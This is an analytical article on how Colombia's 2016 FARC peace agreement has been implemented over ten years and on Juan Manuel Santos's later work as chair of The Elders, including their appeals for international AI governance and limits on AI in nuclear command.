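After five years, 30% of the peace agreement's commitments were complete. After seven, 32% were complete, 19% were at an intermediate stage, 39% had seen minimal progress and 10% had not begun, according to a Notre Dame release republished by IRTF Cleveland. The completed share was 36% in November 2026. At about one percentage point a year, the state will not come close to finishing by 2031, when the fifteen-year plan ends.

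The 36% figure is the share of commitments completed, and it isn't designed to measure their effects on people's lives. Founding a committee and handing out three million hectares of land can each count as one commitment. The easier commitments also tend to get done first, so the rest will probably be harder to complete.

The problem is clearest with land. The United Nations, citing Agriculture Ministry figures, reported that by mid-June 2026 the government had delivered almost 370,000 of the promised 3 million hectares. The new holders had definitive titles to just 114,000 of the hectares delivered, and farmers without titles struggle to borrow or invest. The Comptroller's office, which audits public spending, says the state would need about 400 years to finish at the current pace. It must be using a very strict measure, because the ministry's figures imply roughly 70 more years for delivery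 and 250 for titles. All three estimates far exceed the twelve-year target.

Other parts of the rural chapter have gone better. The state promised to formalise ownership of 7 million hectares for people already on the land, and has done so for 4.1 million. Plans for electricity and internet connections are more than 79% complete, but those for technical assistance, irrigation and mass titling average 19%. Rural poverty, measured by schooling, housing, health and similar conditions, fell from 38.6% in 2018 to 22.4% in 2025, though only part of that fall is due to the agreement.

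#### The court and the FARC leaders

In September 2025 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace issued its first sentence against the FARC. It found seven members of the former secretariat, including Rodrigo Londoño, responsible for a policy of kidnapping with more than 21,000 victims. It sentenced each to eight years of restorative work and restricted liberty, the most the agreement allows for people who confess in time.

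The court's defenders saw this as the outcome the negotiators had promised, because the commanders publicly admitted to kidnapping, which they had long called "retention", and a tribunal put their responsibility on record. Many victims thought eight years without prison was far too little for thousands of kidnappings. The court also took more than seven years to reach the sentence. That is slow for a body that was meant to get the truth quickly by offering lighter sentences, but the judges were building a case about a whole organisation over decades.

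In 2025, the Security Council ended the UN mission's responsibility for checking that the convicted serve these sentences. According to the United Nations, the government and the former FARC have since proposed replacement monitoring that would include the UN human rights office and a mission of the Organization of American States.

#### The armed groups

The war with the FARC ended, but other conflicts have grown in the areas the FARC left. The ELN is still fighting. The Clan del Golfo, a trafficking organisation descended from the paramilitaries, has expanded, as have FARC dissident groups, which now fight each other as well as the army. In April 2026 one dissident group, Estado Mayor Central, set off a bomb on a main road in Cauca, in the south-west, killing 21 civilians. A month later it fought a rival dissident faction in the Amazonian department of Guaviare, and the Ombudsperson's office,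 accompanied by the UN mission and others, retrieved close to 50 bodies, including those of eleven children. The United Nations reported both episodes but judged the country more peaceful overall than in the worst years of the conflict.

ABC News' *Colombia's new government* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, armed groups have grown from 6,000 members at the time of the agreement to almost 30,000. The 6,000 evidently excludes the FARC, since more than 13,600 of its people later disarmed. With them included, armed membership has risen by about half rather than fivefold, which is still a bad result for a peace agreement.

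### The design or the governments?

Some causes of the failure were present from the start. The agreement covered only one of several armed groups in the country, so it could not stop the others from taking over the FARC's territory and drug routes. The first large dissident faction refused to disarm in mid-2016, before anyone had broken a promise. The land programme depended on three or four successive governments continuing to fund it. Congress wrote a duty to comply into the constitution, but each government can still change how it carries out the provisions and which ones it favours, according to *Ex-Colombian president urges peace push with FARC* (2026), a Reuters report in the Taipei Times. Santos went ahead with a fifteen-year plan after losing the vote on it, even though a strong opposition party was promising to rewrite it.

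Santos was also still president for the twenty months after the signing, when the state had its best chance to move into the areas the FARC had left. It largely failed to do so, and he can't blame his successors for that.

Iván Duque, Uribe's protégé, was president from 2018 to 2022. He continued the reintegration programmes but put little effort into land reform. In 2019 he delayed the law governing the Special Jurisdiction for Peace by objecting to six of its articles, until Congress and the Constitutional Court overruled him. That August Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators in Havana, took up arms again and accused the state of betrayal. His reasons were only partly political, since US prosecutors were pursuing his close ally Jesús Santrich for drug trafficking, but the state's slowness made his accusation more convincing.

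Gustavo Petro, a former guerrilla from a different movement, supported the agreement and sped up land delivery, but his main project was "total peace", simultaneous talks with most of the country's armed groups. Santos told reporters that Petro pursued this "at the expense of the deal with the FARC". There is a good argument that total peace also made security worse. The decree for the Estado Mayor Central suspended military operations immediately but left UN verification for later, so no one was checking the truce. However, the armed groups had been growing since at least 2018, before Petro took office.

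Dissident groups are less likely to emerge where implementation is strong, according to a Kroc comparison of peace processes summarised in University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute identifies Colombia's next steps in fourth peace implementation report*. The causation may run partly the other way, because a government can hardly survey farms or build roads in areas that armed groups control. Faster land reform and an earlier state presence would probably have left the groups with fewer recruits, but probably would not have removed the profits from cocaine and illegal gold.

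### De la Espriella and the dispute of 2026

Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing lawyer who had represented people with ties to paramilitary groups, won the presidency in June 2026 by 49.6% to 48.7%. He promised during the campaign to dismantle the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, but at his inauguration in August he said he would respect it, under rigorous oversight. Within three months he had cut its budget, ended talks with the armed groups, declared them terrorists and stepped up the military offensive, MercoPress reports. Closer cooperation with the United States is a prominent part of the strategy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Colombia’s Peace Deal Is Under Strain. Why Is Violence Rising?*.

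His government argues that Colombia paid an enormous sum for a peace that never arrived. On the eve of the tenth anniversary he called the agreement a *bodrio*, roughly "a piece of junk", and said that "the false peace has cost Colombia very dearly". By his figures, reported in Radio Santa Fe's *A diez años de la firma del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026), 178.59 trillion pesos were allocated in ten years, yet Colombia has more than 350,000 hectares of coca and over 28,000 members of armed groups. He also argues that the FARC's victims have received too little material reparation, a complaint many of them share. On this view, talks and truces gave criminals time to grow, and the state must defeat them before it can develop anything.

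Foreign minister Omar Bula told the UN Security Council in October that Colombia's substantive obligations under the peace agreement would stand and that only the "extraordinary mechanism of verification" should change, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Gobierno del presidente De la Espriella reafirmó su compromiso con implementación* (2026). He wanted the UN mission to concentrate on former combatants' reintegration and safety. The Council renewed the mission for a year with that focus, so it will no longer monitor rural reform, the chapter of the agreement on which the state is furthest behind.

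The government's strongest numbers are those on coca and armed groups. Its claim that more than 132,000 people have been killed since the agreement is misleading, because that is about 13,000 a year, close to Colombia's total for all murders, including robberies and domestic killings. The spending figure of 178.59 trillion pesos is also ambiguous, because 109.34 trillion of it belongs to 2023–2026, which would have left land reform little time to show results. De la Espriella himself blames the state of the public finances on waste and corruption under Petro, which is a criticism of how a government spent money and does not prove that the agreement was wrong.

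In Oslo in September, Santos urged the new president to carry out the agreement in full. He called it a way to find common ground in a polarised country and "perhaps one of the best programs of government" available to him. At the Universidad de los Andes in October, he admitted that implementation had been difficult and warned that young people without education or jobs are the "raw material" of the mafias.

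By November he was openly critical, telling the news agency AFP in *Colombia violence needs carrot-and-stick approach* (2026) that trying to defeat the armed groups by force alone was destined to fail. He has some standing to say so, because as a minister he dealt the FARC some of its heaviest losses and then found that he still had to negotiate. De la Espriella's supporters can reply that those losses made the FARC negotiate, and that Santos kept bombing it during the talks.

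Santos accepts the need for force, but he also wants the government to complete the unfinished part of his own agreement, above all by bringing land, roads and legal work to the regions where criminal groups recruit. He can't simply want more negotiations like those he conducted in Havana, because he has criticised Petro for bargaining with scattered criminal groups. Even a willing government would need years to deliver the land, roads and jobs, and De la Espriella's term ends in 2030.

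## What has he done since leaving office, and what does he argue as chair of The Elders?

Santos left the presidency in August 2018 and has not held public office since. He has worked with universities, foundations and international commissions, most of them concerned with war, drugs, poverty or the environment. His main posts have been:

- Harvard University, autumn 2018 to spring 2019. On his last day as president, Harvard Kennedy School named him an Angelopoulos fellow, a post for leaders coming out of high office.
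- International Crisis Group, from September 2018. Crisis Group (2018) appointed him a trustee of the organisation, which works to prevent and end wars.
- Global Commission on Drug Policy, from January 2019. This group of former leaders and other public figures campaigns against drug prohibition, and it announced his arrival in *Juan Manuel Santos, former President of Colombia and Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* (2019).
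- The Elders, as a member from January 2019 and as chair from November 2024.
- University of Oxford, for three years. ODID, the university's Department of International Development, made him a visiting professor working on poverty and peacebuilding.
- University of Notre Dame, from 2022. The Keough School of Global Affairs made him a distinguished policy fellow, and he co-taught a master's course on the Colombian peace process.
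- Columbia University. He has been the George W. Ball adjunct professor there, and Columbia University's *2025–26 Carnegie Distinguished Fellows* includes him in that year's group.

He also chairs the Compaz Foundation, which he created to support peacebuilding in Colombia, and sits on the boards of the Rockefeller Foundation and the Wildlife Conservation Society, according to Columbia SIPA's profile. His books include one about the peace process with the FARC and a later one about fighting poverty in Colombia, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Board of Trustees* page.

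Columbia's profile also lists Santos as a senior policy fellow at Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, which monitors his own peace agreement. This raises a question about the institute's independence. It has not given the agreement high scores, but readers of those scores should know about the connection.

When he joined the drug commission, Santos spoke of the "failed war on drugs" and called his government's crop substitution programme the most forward-looking to date. He didn't mention that announcing the programme had encouraged coca planting.

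### What The Elders can and cannot do

The Elders are former heads of state and other public figures who do not represent any government's interests. Archbishop Desmond Tutu was the first chair. Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, followed him, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, took over in 2018. On 31 October 2024 The Elders announced that Santos would succeed her. Robinson stayed on as a member.

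When Santos joined The Elders, he thanked the members for their "support and advice" during his own peace negotiations, according to *Roles*, a page on his website.

The members visit conflict zones, talk privately with leaders, brief bodies such as the UN Security Council and publish joint statements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out their plans on that subject, The Elders promise to provide "a moral voice" and to use their "convening power", their ability to bring together people who would not otherwise meet.

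The Elders can't make anyone act, since they have no power to pass laws, impose sanctions or vote at the United Nations. Governments can also refuse them entry, as Zimbabwe's did in 2008 when Annan, Jimmy Carter and Graça Machel wanted to look into the country's humanitarian crisis. Their influence depends on leaders being willing to talk to them and on the press reporting what they say. It is also hard to measure, because a successful private conversation may leave no public record, and a government that does what The Elders asked might have done it anyway.

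### Ukraine and Gaza

In August 2022, Santos went to Ukraine with former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. They met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and victims of Russian atrocities in Bucha and Irpin, two towns near Kyiv. The Elders gave that date when they announced Santos's appointment as chair, but their biography of him puts the visit in August 2023, which appears to be a mistake.

Santos had seen in Havana how much victims could change a negotiation, so it was in character for him to meet victims in Ukraine. But there was no negotiation there for them to change, and the visit gave Ukrainians public support from two well-known statesmen, a more modest contribution than mediation.

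Other members have done most of The Elders' public work on Israel and Palestine. Robinson and Ban visited in June 2023 and reported mounting evidence that Israel's rule over the Palestinians met the legal definition of apartheid. In August 2025, with Santos as chair, Robinson and the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark went to the Egyptian side of the Gaza border. The Elders then spoke for the first time of an "unfolding genocide" in Gaza and blamed Israel for famine there. Israel rejects these accusations.

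Those were his colleagues' words, but as chair Santos shares responsibility for the group's position. Accusing a government of genocide makes that government less likely to want The Elders as mediators, but they evidently decided that speaking out mattered more.

### When is silence complicity?

Santos took up that choice between speaking out and keeping quiet in the Nelson Mandela Annual Lecture in Cape Town on 6 November 2026. According to *Santos warns against the comfort of silence in Nelson Mandela lecture* (Kathrada, 2026), he argued that governments become complicit when they could oppose an injustice but stay silent because speaking would be awkward or expensive. In his view, each unanswered violation sets a precedent for the next, and over time the strongest states replace the law with their own will.

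In *My message from South Africa*, a newsletter he wrote after the lecture, Santos said that states were openly disregarding the UN Charter, that the International Criminal Court was under attack, and that leaders must say "might is not right". In 1996 he had told Mandela that Colombians were so used to violence that many no longer saw war as a tragedy, and he now sees governments getting used to war in the same way. ABC Color's *Expresidente Santos llama a no "guardar silencio"* (2026) reports that he repeated the warning in Santo Domingo on 12 November while accepting a prize from the Dominican judiciary.

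Santos did not treat all silence as cowardice. He said that peace sometimes needs confidentiality and patience, and that words spoken too early or in anger can close off options that should stay open. The difficulty, in Kathrada's summary, is knowing when discretion helps peace and when it protects injustice.

He gave no general rule for telling the two apart, but his career includes an example of each. The secrecy of his first contacts with the FARC probably saved the talks. But his public silence about the false positives until late 2008 helped the killers more than anyone else, whatever he was doing inside the ministry. One difference is that the victims' relatives were asking for the truth all along. A reasonable first test would be whether the people being harmed want the silence broken.

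He also wrote in his newsletter, without giving a source, that half of all peace agreements fail within five years "for lack of implementation". This claim is doubtful because agreements fail for many reasons, and slow implementation can be a result of renewed fighting as well as a cause.

### AI and the other existential threats

The Elders use "existential threat" for dangers that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation, and they name four: the climate and nature crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Santos gave nearly the same list at Columbia in September 2025, according to *President Santos Urges Leaders to Embrace the Power of Civil Discourse* (Ortiz De Leon, 2025). He has a long record on climate and the environment, but he took up AI late and mostly through texts he signed with others.

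#### A treaty on the nuclear model

In 2023, while Robinson was still chair, Santos and ten other members signed an appeal on AI. The Elders wrote that without proper global regulation, the speed of progress in AI posed "an existential threat to humanity". They said uncontrolled AI could make catastrophes such as an accidental nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic more likely. They were also alarmed that the heads of AI companies admitted to building systems that no one fully understood.

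The Elders proposed that one or more countries ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, the UN's panel of legal experts, draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. They drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up the right to build nuclear weapons, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that those states comply.

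The comparison has a well-known weakness. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce, whereas an AI model is software that someone can copy in minutes. The same model may also help both a doctor and a bomb-maker. The advanced chips needed to train the largest models are easier to count, so some inspection is possible, but counting chips doesn't reveal what a finished model can do. The Commission also tends to spend years on a draft, which is slow for a danger The Elders described as urgent.

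The Elders took a more cautious tone in February 2024, when they published the *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems the year before. The two organisations wrote that "we do not yet know how significant" the emerging risks of AI will be. They asked governments to "start to build" global governance and didn't mention a treaty or an agency. The letter covered all four threats, and the organisations were least sure about AI.

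Governments had just adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology, and by 21 October 2024, ten days before Santos was announced as chair, The Elders (2024) were urging them to follow through on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN has since set up the panel. The Elders supported it, but governments had put it on the agenda first.

#### His own voice: the Doomsday Clock

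Santos gave his own views on AI in January 2025, at the unveiling of the Doomsday Clock in Washington. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself, and that year it moved the hands to 89 seconds to midnight, the closest they had ever been. Santos said in his speech, *Every second counts*, that AI "is racing ahead of our ability to govern it". He was most worried about its military use, because hostile states were automating warfare while holding over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. He also blamed new technologies for much of the spread of misinformation.

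Much of the speech was about older dangers. He criticised President Trump's plans to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, but welcomed Trump's wish to discuss reducing nuclear arsenals with Russia and China. He urged countries to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and said half the world's states had signed it. No nuclear-armed state has signed, so although the treaty can stigmatise nuclear weapons, it doesn't remove any.

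That September Santos was among more than 200 public figures who called for binding international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or carry out mass surveillance, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). The idea is to prohibit a few uses that nearly everyone finds unacceptable, which is easier to negotiate than rules for the whole technology. In early December 2026 governments still had no such agreement.

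#### The March call to action

On 27 March 2026 Santos and four other members of The Elders published an appeal with eleven outside figures. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) called the gap between what AI can do and how governments manage it a crisis. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Kate Crawford, who is known for her work on AI's social and environmental harms. Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, also signed.

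The text reflects that mixture, giving equal space to weapons and security, human rights, and the environment. The Elders and their co-signatories wrote about surveillance, discrimination, disinformation, and the electricity and water that data centres use, and argued that "AI safety" should also cover social, political and economic effects. They warned of possibly catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but did not use the word "existential" or mention the loss of control over AI that worries Bengio and Russell.

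A wider list of harms attracts more allies, especially in countries where unemployment or water shortages are a more immediate concern than losing control of AI, but it also makes the request vaguer. The signatories asked governments to regulate companies and to hold a more inclusive global dialogue, but did not say which rule should come first. Some of their evidence was also imprecise. They wrote that AI data centres use more electricity than entire countries, but many industries use more than the smallest countries do.

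The Elders' website now attributes one sentence from the appeal, "There is nothing inevitable about how AI develops", to Santos alone. It probably expresses his view, but sixteen people signed the appeal. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that promotes the use of AI for public benefit, supports The Elders' work on AI.

#### Nuclear command and a "coordinated slowdown"

In July 2026 Nobel laureates met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. Santos made his most precise argument on AI so far in his speech there, *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*. He said nuclear states may broadly accept that a human should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they understand too little about what happens as they build AI into the systems behind decisions to use them. No existing nuclear agreement takes AI into account.

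Santos warned that the more leaders rely on AI when deciding how to respond to a warning of attack, the greater the risk of losing "meaningful human control". His concern is not limited to machines that launch missiles on their own. A president may have only minutes to respond, and if AI has selected and interpreted the information, the president can give the order personally and still have little independent basis for it. Requiring a person to press the button would therefore not be enough to prevent this loss of control.

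He was also harsher about Trump than he had been eighteen months earlier, naming him alongside Vladimir Putin as a leader who makes open nuclear threats.

Santos and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor and fellow laureate, then signed the assembly's declaration, which The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) gives in full. The signatories called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and said that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. They wanted AI companies to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable when the models break them. They also opposed fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, unless someone can monitor and stop it.

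The declaration's most ambitious request was for governments and companies to make possible a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI development, with shared ways to verify that everyone was complying. Verification matters because a company or country that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. The declaration gives few details of how verification would work.

#### The September principles

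Two months later, The Elders seemed to take a different position. In their AI Principles for Leaders, published on 21 September 2026, they wrote that the goal of international cooperation "is not to slow progress" but to make AI safe and beneficial. The two texts don't strictly conflict, since a government might want the ability to slow down without making that its goal, but they give different impressions of what Santos wants. The July declaration came from a whole assembly and the September principles from The Elders, and he didn't make clear in his own speeches at the Clock and the Vatican how fast AI should advance. The softer wording in September may have been meant for governments that fear falling behind.

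The Elders were sharper elsewhere in the principles, where they accused governments of failing to protect people from AI's "existential and other threats". They had left out the word "existential" in March. They wrote that AI "must never control humans", and rejected both weapons that select their own targets and commercial AI systems that influence who is targeted. They told leaders to break up excessive concentrations of power and warned that nobody can govern an industry while depending on it for advice, infrastructure or campaign support.

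They also asked leaders to listen to the AI companies that are calling for stronger rules. This is slightly at odds with the warning about taking the industry's advice, because a large company may favour rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. But it is harder for a government to argue that regulation would ruin an industry when parts of that industry are asking for it.

The Elders' 2023 proposal for a safety agency is no longer prominent. On their AI page they now write of working "towards a global norm-setting body", which could be much weaker than an inspectorate. In September they asked the United States and China to begin negotiating common safety standards. This is more realistic in one respect, because the most powerful AI companies are concentrated in those two countries and a treaty without them would achieve little. But it also gives the two governments a veto over rules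 that would affect everyone else, which is awkward for a group that wants poorer countries to have more say. The Elders still believe that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that no country can manage AI alone. They also still cite nuclear arms control as a precedent, and now add the chemical weapons ban and the repair of the ozone layer.

The Elders published their principles, by design or luck, just before Xi Jinping was to visit Trump in Washington. That day, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, told readers of the Center for European Policy Analysis to expect little agreement on AI from the meeting. But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held talks on AI, although Trump was publicly rejecting limits on it. The summit ended without an AI safety deal. Prescott (2026), in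 *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blamed Washington, Beijing and the AI industry for choosing "ceremony over action".

Santos's account of how he made peace suggests why the request is so hard to meet. At Columbia he named three conditions for the talks with the FARC: the guerrillas had to be unable to win militarily, their leaders had to have a personal stake in the outcome, and neighbouring countries had to stop sheltering them. The first is the hardest to reproduce with AI, because the United States and China both still have reason to think they might win.
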